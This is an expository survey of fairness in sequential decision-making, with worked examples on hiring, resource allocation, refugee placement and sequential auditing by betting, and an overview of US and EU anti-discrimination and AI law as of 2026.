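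Fairness can depend on who is asking, even when timing isn't a problem. In Arsenis and Kleinberg's example, a ride service has one driver and two users, one of whom requests a ride every day and the other every ninth day. If the service tosses a coin whenever both ask, it refuses half of the occasional user's requests but only 6% of the daily user's. Giving the occasional user priority 90% of the time makes both refusal rates 10%.

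Ordinary hiring rules break both conditions. Suppose Ana is a good candidate with probability 1/2 and Beth with probability 2/3, and the employer hires the first good one. If Ana is good, she gets the job when she comes first, but when she comes second she gets it only if Beth is not good, which has probability 1/3.

A fair rule can give each of them a 60% chance if she is good:

1. If Ana comes first and is good, the employer hires her with probability 60%.
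2. Ana takes the job 30% of the time overall, so it is still open for Beth 70% of the time.
3. If it is open and Beth is good, the employer hires her with probability 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Her chance, if she is good, is then 0.7 × 0.86, or 60%.

If Beth comes first, she takes the job 40% of the time. Ana then gets it whenever it is open and she is good, so her chance is again 60%. The employer turns away some good candidates to leave room for whoever comes second, so it fills the job 70% of the time, instead of the 83% under the ordinary rule.

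In general, the employer can satisfy both conditions and still get at least half of the prophet's value, the same guarantee as without the conditions. The proof starts with hiring chances p*(x) for which the expected number of people hired is at most one and the expected value is at least the prophet's, then halves each chance. The employer now hires someone with probability at most one half, so the job is still open with probability at least one half when each candidate arrives. This is enough to give each candidate the halved chance.

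An employer that knows no probabilities can still meet both conditions, with a guarantee of one-ninth, if it has two past values for each candidate drawn from the same distribution as her own. It sets a standard using one past value for each candidate. It then hires the first candidate to beat this standard, but only if the second past values for her and for everyone still to come fall short of it. These second values stand in for people the employer has not yet met, so a candidate faces equally strong competition wherever she comes in the order.

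### When the employer must hire someone

The halved rule leaves the job empty at least half the time. Arsenis and Kleinberg prove that if the employer must fill it, neither fairness condition allows any guarantee. The last candidate must get the job if it is still open, whatever her value. Under identity-independent fairness, the other candidates' chances then cannot depend on value either, so each of the n candidates gets the job with probability 1/n. Under time-independent fairness, each person could have come last in another order, so her chance cannot depend on her value in any order.

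Suppose each of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. On average, the prophet gets about 63 and an employer bound by either condition gets 1. The ratio can become arbitrarily bad with more candidates and rarer talent. In the version of the secretary problem with equal positions, an employer who must hire someone still succeeds 25% of the time, because a strong candidate need not have the same chance in every position.

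### Reserving places for groups

With several places to fill, a decision-maker can also set requirements for groups. *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee* (Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller with B identical units and buyers who arrive in any order, each offering a price for one unit. A buyer may belong to several groups. The seller does not know how many buyers will come or which groups they belong to.

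One requirement is a quota of at least mⱼ units for each group j. The seller sets these units aside and accepts the first mⱼ buyers from each group whatever they offer. After that, it accepts only offers above a threshold that rises as stock runs out. An accepted buyer who belongs to two groups counts towards both quotas.

Early arrivals have an advantage here, unlike in the secretary problem, where they do badly. A seller with three units reserved for a group must accept its first three members, because no more might come, and may then have to refuse a much higher offer from the fourth. Zargari and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness between individuals. They also note that people may disagree about whether quotas should be equal or proportional to group size.

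Their alternative looks at how much value each group receives. Let Uⱼ(x) be the total of the accepted offers from group j under allocation x. With K groups, x is *β-proportionally fair* if, for every other allocation w,

(1/K) × Σⱼ Uⱼ(w)/Uⱼ(x) ≤ β

Suppose there are ten units and two groups, each with ten members who all offer 1. If each group gets five units, the average on the left is 1 for every w that uses all ten units, so β = 1. If the first group gets eight units and the second gets two, the average is highest when w gives all ten units to the second group. It is then (0/8 + 10/2)/2 = 2.5, so β = 2.5.

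Nobody can guarantee β = 1 without knowing who will come. Zargari and colleagues' algorithm gives each group and each pair of groups its own budget, and keeps a share b of the units for the best offers from anyone. Each budget has a threshold that rises as the budget runs down. With two groups, offers between 1 and 10, and b set to 0, their formulas give a guaranteed β of about 5 and a total of at least 10% of the highest possible. When b is 1/2, β is about 10 and the total is at least 20% of the highest possible. With no fairness requirement, the best guarantee is 30%. These figures are for the worst possible order of arrivals, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary day's trading.

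### When the people choosing disagree

Fairness can also concern the people who make the choice. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) describes a mathematics department whose hiring board is half theoreticians and half applied mathematicians. The board fills two posts from six candidates and decides on each candidate as she arrives. The theoreticians score the candidates 0, 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the applied mathematicians score them 2, 0, 0, 3, 1 and 3.

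Hiring the fourth and sixth candidates gives the highest total, 6, but nothing to the theoreticians. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin propose three rules that take account of both camps. One hires the first and second candidates, for a total of 3. The other two hire the third and either the fourth or the sixth, for a total of 5. All three give each camp someone from its own field.

They also prove that *extended justified representation*, a standard requirement from voting theory, cannot be guaranteed. The requirement applies when a group makes up at least t/k of the board, where k is the number of posts, and all its members give each of t candidates at least some minimum score. At least one member's scores for the people hired must then add up to at least the sum of those minimum scores.

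The proof works even if the board need only deliver a tenth of what the requirement promises. Take a board of two people with two posts:

1. The first candidate scores 0.9 with one member and 0 with the other. The member who likes her is half the board, and nobody later may appeal to him. The board must hire her, or he could end up with nothing.
2. The second candidate scores 0.9 with the other member only, and the board must hire her for the same reason.
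3. Two more candidates come, and both members score each of them at 5. Both posts are already full.

Together the members deserved a score of 10, so at least one of them should have got 1, but each got 0.9. Giving the late candidates higher scores rules out any other fraction. Earlier research had found a good approximation when board members could only approve or disapprove of each candidate, so the difficulty comes from graded scores, which let later candidates be far better than earlier ones.

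### A running price on imbalance

Over a long stream of arrivals, a decision-maker does not need to reserve anything in advance. Chen and colleagues propose a method for sharing jobs among workers in which the penalty on each imbalance changes after every decision. Optimisation researchers call this a *primal-dual* method, in which the decisions are the primal variables and the penalties are the dual variables.

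Suppose every job earns 1 if worker A does it and 0.75 if worker B does it. The platform allows A's average workload to exceed B's by at most 0.2 jobs per round. In each round:

1. The platform subtracts a surcharge from what A would earn and gives the job to whoever then comes out ahead.
2. It calculates the round's gap in workload, which is 1 if A did the job and −1 if B did.
3. It raises the surcharge by a step size times the gap minus 0.2. With a step size of 0.25, the surcharge rises by 0.2 after a job for A and falls by 0.3 after a job for B.

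| Round | Surcharge on A | A's earnings after surcharge | B's earnings | Job goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | A |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | B |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | A |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | B |

The surcharge then returns to 0 and the cycle repeats. A does 60% of the jobs and B does 40%, which is exactly the permitted gap. The platform needed no information about later jobs, and the surcharge took effect from the start, unlike a shield that intervenes when the total nears its limit.

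The method also allows exceptions. If B would earn only 0.2 on the job in round 3, A gets it despite the surcharge of 0.4. The surcharge then rises to 0.6, which favours B on later jobs. In this example, the surcharge always equals 0.25 times the excess, which is the amount by which the total imbalance so far exceeds what is permitted. As long as the surcharge stays bounded, so does the excess, and the average excess per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Chen and colleagues' full method uses steps that shrink over time, which is why their bound on the total excess grows as √T.

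### Placing refugee families

A price can also ration scarce places, but it may treat nearly identical people very differently. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example about refugee resettlement, where agencies place families in towns with limited housing and existing algorithms maximise the number who find work.

Suppose 5,000 families arrive in 50 batches of 100, and two cities have 2,500 houses each. Half the families have a 70% chance of finding work in city 1 and a 30% chance in city 2. For the other half, the chances are 69% and 31%. The algorithm subtracts a price of 0.39 from the value of a house in city 1. For the first group, city 1 is then worth 0.31 and city 2 is worth 0.30, so the algorithm sends them all to city 1. For the second group, city 1 is worth 0.30 and city 2 is worth 0.31, so they all go to city 2. The first group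 ends up with a 70% chance of finding work and the second with a 31% chance, even though their chances in each city differ by only one percentage point.

En and colleagues give each family a lottery over cities instead. For any two families in the same batch, their rule is

γ × (family 1's expected chance of work − family 2's) ≤ d(family 1, family 2)

This is the Lipschitz condition applied to expected outcomes, and a larger γ makes it stricter. In the example, if d is 0.01 and γ is 1, the best lotteries send about 51% of one kind and 49% of the other to city 1. The expected number of families who find work falls by about 1%, from 2,525 to about 2,501. En and colleagues don't require similar realised outcomes, because in some cases the only way to ensure them would be to place nobody.

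The *price of fairness* is provably bounded. For γ of at least 1/2, the best fair allocation achieves at least a constant times 1/γ of the value of the best unrestricted one. The proof builds up the lotteries from the unrestricted solution. Whenever a family is about to fall too far behind a similar one, it starts copying the allocation of a family that is ahead. If all families need the same resources and each uses one house, the construction guarantees 3/8 of the unrestricted value at γ = 1/2.

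For a stricter rule, the proof scales down every family's chance of a house, to half at γ = 1 and an eighth at γ = 4. Gaps between families shrink because more of them go without a house. An actual algorithm would search for a better solution, but the rule allows making everyone worse off.

The online algorithm combines this rule with a penalty for using each resource. For each batch, it chooses the fair lotteries with the highest expected employment after subtracting the penalties for the houses used. It then draws the assignments and raises the penalty for any resource that is being used faster than planned. For T batches of fixed size, its regret against the best fair allocation is of order √T. The analysed version leaves a whole batch without places if the draw exceeds the remaining capacity, though an agency could be more lenient.

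En and colleagues tested it on survey data from 3,674 refugee families at six sites in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. A model predicted each family's chance of work at every site, since the data show only what happened where the family really lived. The expected numbers of families with work were:

| | No fairness rule | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arrivals known in advance | 2,679 | 2,673 | 2,647 | 2,450 | 1,974 |
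| Families arrive in batches | 2,584 | 2,396 | 2,376 | 2,234 | 1,946 |

When all arrivals are known, requiring fairness at γ = 1 causes a loss of just over 1%. Between the two online algorithms, which is the comparison that matters to an agency, the loss is 8%. Most of that 8% already occurs at γ = 0.5, a rule so loose that it causes almost no loss when arrivals are known. The fair algorithm therefore seems to lose more from deciding batch by batch than from the fairness rule itself.

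Without the fairness rule, about a quarter of pairs of families in the same batch were treated more differently than γ = 1 allows, and a substantial number of families had almost no chance of finding work. The fair algorithm avoided those worst outcomes, and the average and median chances of finding work were similar.

Families in different batches get no such protection. If the houses in the best city run out in week 40, a family that arrives in week 41 has worse prospects than an identical one that came earlier. The agency would have to keep houses empty for families who might never come to ensure that nobody does worse than a similar earlier arrival.

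## Auditing and regulating systems that learn while they decide

When an agency places families in batches, or a lender updates its policy every quarter, an auditor never has a finished dataset to test. The auditor also wants to stop an unfair system as soon as the evidence justifies it.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a lender accepts two groups at exactly the same rate. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level then has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a gap, provided that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If she instead tests the whole record after every 100 applicants and stops at the first significant result, she gives chance many opportunities to mislead her. For large samples, the figures are:

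| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Two tests on separate data would raise at least one false alarm 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). The figure here is slightly lower because the second test reuses the data from the first. If the auditor never stops testing, a false alarm will eventually occur.

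An auditor could make each test stricter than the last, for example by starting at a level of 2.5% and halving it each time. The levels then add up to at most 5%. But the tenth test has a level of about 0.005%, so an unfair lender that passes the early tests may go undetected for a long time.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that the auditor can check after every decision. Its *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test tries to refute, is that the system's average output is the same in both groups, or μ₀ = μ₁. If the averages cover all applicants, this is demographic parity. If they cover only people who would repay, it is equal opportunity. The auditor bets imaginary money against the null hypothesis:

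1. She starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of decisions, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ between −1/2 and 1/2.
3. She multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁), where Ŷ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal.
4. She reports unfairness if her wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate she will tolerate.

For α = 5%, the auditor's wealth threshold is 20. If the lender is fair, the expected multiplier on each bet is 1 whatever stake she chooses, so no betting strategy can increase her wealth on average. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, she could stop betting there and have an average wealth above her starting wealth of 1, which is impossible. The chance of wrongly flagging a fair lender is therefore at most 5% over the whole audit, however often she checks the results and whenever she stops.

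Suppose the lender accepts 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, and the stake λ is 0.4. In 35% of pairs, only the person from group 0 gets a loan, and the auditor's wealth rises by 40%. In 15% of pairs, only the person from group 1 gets one, and her wealth falls by 40%. The other pairs leave her wealth unchanged. Her wealth grows by about 4% per pair and reaches 20 after about 73 pairs. If the acceptance rates are 55% and 50%, the best stake is 0.1 and she needs about 1,200 pairs.

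A real auditor doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts it after each result. They prove that for a gap of Δ, the expected number of pairs before an alarm is at most of order

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

No test can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

The betting method was compared with repeated ordinary tests on models trained on credit, census and health insurance data, with gaps of about 3, 9 and 6 percentage points respectively. At any given false alarm rate, betting almost always detected the gap fastest. Uncorrected repeated testing was occasionally faster, but only at false alarm rates above 50%. Repeated testing with increasingly strict significance levels was generally slower than betting.

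When one group is rare, the auditor must wait for its next member before betting again, and she uses the average for the other group's members who arrived in the meantime. Auditing a lender's treatment of a small minority can therefore take years, even if the lender has many applicants.

A regulator may also permit a small gap, ε. The auditor then splits her initial wealth between two bets, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts ε from the difference in each. The time to detection grows as 1/(Δ − ε)², so with a true gap Δ of 6 percentage points, a tolerance of 5 points makes the audit roughly 36 times as long as a tolerance of zero. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same difficulty with another sequential test, which was often inconclusive for models close to the limit. Their test can report compliance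 as well as violation, but its thresholds lack exact error guarantees. In the betting test, the absence of an alarm may mean only that the auditor has too little data.

### When the policy changes or outcomes are missing

The betting test remains valid when a lender changes its policy between rounds, however often, if the null hypothesis is that the gap is zero in every round. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 rounds and then an unfair one. The betting test kept its false alarm rate within the limit, but the ordinary test with stricter levels sometimes exceeded its limit because it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter.

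Late changes take longer to detect. The proof allows for a detection delay equal to the fair period before the change, so after ten fair years, several unfair ones could go undetected. An auditor can reduce this problem by reserving part of her initial wealth to start a new series of bets each year. A temporary gap may also close before her wealth reaches the threshold.

One-sided feedback is harder to deal with when the auditor is testing equal opportunity, because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. Chugg and colleagues allow unrepresentative samples if the auditor weights each person by

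how common such people are in the population / how common they are in the sample

The weights must be finite, so every kind of person needs some chance of appearing in the sample. If one kind appears at a tenth of its true frequency, the bound on detection time is about 100 times as large as with a representative sample. The auditor must also know the population's make-up, or at least limits on it. An audit for equal opportunity cannot meet these conditions using the records of a lender with a fixed cutoff.

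The lender could solve this by accepting a random 5% of all applicants, whatever their scores. Among the randomly accepted applicants who repay, the auditor can compare how often the lender's usual policy would have accepted members of each group. If 80% repay and the acceptance rates are 55% and 50%, as in the earlier example, she needs about 1,200 repayers from each group, which means about 30,000 applicants from each.

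### What the main laws measure

A statistical alarm is not a legal finding. US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The main laws differ in what they compare and over what period:

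| Rule | Time span | What counts | Use of group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | One decision or a pattern | The reason for the decision | Generally barred as a reason |
| US disparate impact, with the four-fifths rule | A hiring period, reviewed at least yearly | Realised selections | Needed to measure impact |
| New York City bias audits | An audit within the past year | Realised selections or scores | Needed to measure impact |
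| GDPR, Article 22 | One decision | The automated decision | Strict limits on data about race or ethnicity |
| EU AI Act | The system's lifetime | Design, testing and monitoring | Sensitive data allowed for correcting bias, under strict conditions |

None of these rules specifies whether equal probabilities are enough when the realised decisions are unequal. In practice, the US and New York measures use realised decisions, so a policy that gives both groups equal probabilities can still fail by chance.

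### Employment law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. An employer whose selection method has a disparate impact must show that the method is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", and even then it loses if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. When the method is a system that is still learning, a better alternative may become apparent only after thousands of decisions. No court appears to have ruled on when an employer using such a system should have found the alternative.

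The *four-fifths rule* comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. For each group, an employer divides the number of people hired by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Under the guidelines, employers should do this calculation at least once a year for each job, and the results are interpreted in light of sample size and statistical significance.

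When hiring is continuous, the result depends heavily on the period measured. If 20 people from each of two groups apply every month and each has a 30% chance of a job, the monthly ratio of the lower hiring rate to the higher falls below 0.8 about 62% of the time, even though nobody is treated unfairly. Over a year, with 240 applicants from each group, this happens about 11% of the time. But annual totals can hide the effect of a new policy. If an employer hires 30% of both groups through June, then 36% of one and 24% of the other, the ratio is 0.67 for the second half of the year but 0.82 for the whole year. The guidelines have no rule that an update to an algorithm starts a new period.

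An auditor can also use the betting test for this rule. If she multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(0.8Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁), with λ between 0 and 1, she cannot expect to gain when group 1's chance of a job is at least 80% of group 0's. She could start a new series of bets at each update if she divides her initial wealth among them. This would test the probabilities behind the hiring decisions, whereas the four-fifths rule compares the realised rates.

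An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but a president cannot repeal Title VII, and workers can still sue. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. The EEOC had issued no final rule by July 2026, and other agencies would keep their own interpretations.

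A Justice Department opinion goes further and presumes that selection methods are job-related. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible.

Employers who correct a disparity by using group membership risk a claim of disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has barred them from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex. Ranking candidates within their own groups, or raising one group's acceptance probabilities more than another's to achieve parity, would be hard to defend under this provision.

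In June 2026, the EEOC also voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, according to CUPA-HR, an association for university personnel staff. Employers could previously cite good-faith reliance on these guidelines as a defence. That defence is no longer available, according to *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable.

Auditors may also lose data. The EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The vote began a rulemaking process but did not itself end the reports.

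### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination by lenders, and for almost 50 years its main regulation, Regulation B, also recognised disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. In the rule's official text, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws, but acknowledges that reports from both houses of Congress supported the older reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

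The rule faces two lawsuits. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the first, in the District of Columbia. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announces the second, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association, with the centre among their lawyers. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to defend a neutral cutoff that a credit card company no longer has to defend under ECOA.

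The same rule restricts *special purpose credit programs*, which let lenders serve people who probably could not get credit on ordinary terms. These programs were the clearest legal basis for exploring within a group that lenders had excluded. For-profit lenders could previously define such a group by race or sex if they had a written plan and met other conditions. According to the summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule now prohibits them from defining it by race, colour, national origin or sex.

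Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, except for mortgages. Auditors therefore often have to guess race from names and addresses, and errors in those guesses can hide or exaggerate a racial gap.

### New York City's annual audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out categories that make up less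 than 2% of the data.

The law does not require any particular result, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also does not set how long a period the audit data must cover. A system that updates itself every week could go through 52 versions before the next audit, and the published ratio might combine data from several of them. The law does not require the auditor to find out which applicants would have done the job well, so the audit cannot test equal opportunity.

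### European rules on automated and learning systems

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human review, give her views and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

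Article 22 does not mention lotteries, but human review could interfere with one. If staff often reverse random refusals, the recorded probabilities no longer match people's true chances of acceptance, and an auditor who uses them as weights will get the wrong answer. The lender would need to record the reversals and estimate how they changed those chances.

The EU's AI Act counts hiring and credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. A lender that refuses a group and then retrains its model without that group's outcomes seems to fit this description, but no court or regulator appears to have decided whether missing outcomes count. Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy, and Liu and colleagues point out that missing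 outcomes can make assessments of accuracy incorrect.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A bandit algorithm's update rule is easy to document, but nobody can list every policy it will produce. A fairness shield with a fixed limit might help define the permitted changes. The Act does not specify how narrowly the provider must define them.

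Article 10 allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps with testing and training, but it does not give providers general permission to vary people's chances by race.

These duties were originally due to apply to hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A provider relying on the later date needs to confirm that the postponement has become law.

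### Is it lawful to explore at random?

Lotteries produce the data that learning and auditing need, but Lee and colleagues argue that they can create legal risk. Two applicants with the same features may get different answers, and a lender might refuse someone whom its own model expects to repay. A claim under European discrimination law may depend on whether a comparable person received better treatment, and a lottery makes such a person easy to find. They consider the risk greatest when decisions have serious consequences, when treating individuals alike is especially important, or when there are too few decisions to benefit from the learning. They leave a full legal analysis to future work, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on randomised exploration in lending or hiring.

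Giving different answers to applicants with the same record is not in itself discrimination. In a disparate-treatment case, the applicant must show that a protected trait was a reason for the decision. A lottery with the same odds for everyone with the same record is evidence against that, but the lender would need to keep the odds and result of every draw. A bigger difficulty in the United States is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and "your income was too low" is a poor explanation if someone with the same income was approved by lottery.

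Lee and colleagues also argue that refusing to explore is not neutral, because it in effect assumes that everyone below the cutoff would default. They say this assumption does most harm to groups that lenders excluded in the past. They distinguish exploration aimed at uncertain cases from affirmative action because it favours applicants based on uncertainty instead of group membership. The distinction is clearest if the lender calculates uncertainty without using race or sex. A court might see the policy differently if the lender chose its measure of uncertainty to favour one group.

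The safest design is probably to explore only by accepting people whom the usual policy would refuse. If a lender does this, nobody loses a loan because of random exploration, although some of the extra borrowers may default. An employer with a fixed number of interviews can't do this, because every exploratory interview takes a place from someone else.

The CFPB's rule has given US lenders more reason under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act to avoid exploration. A neutral cutoff that keeps excluding a group is now less likely to make a lender liable, while exploring by race still risks a disparate-treatment claim.
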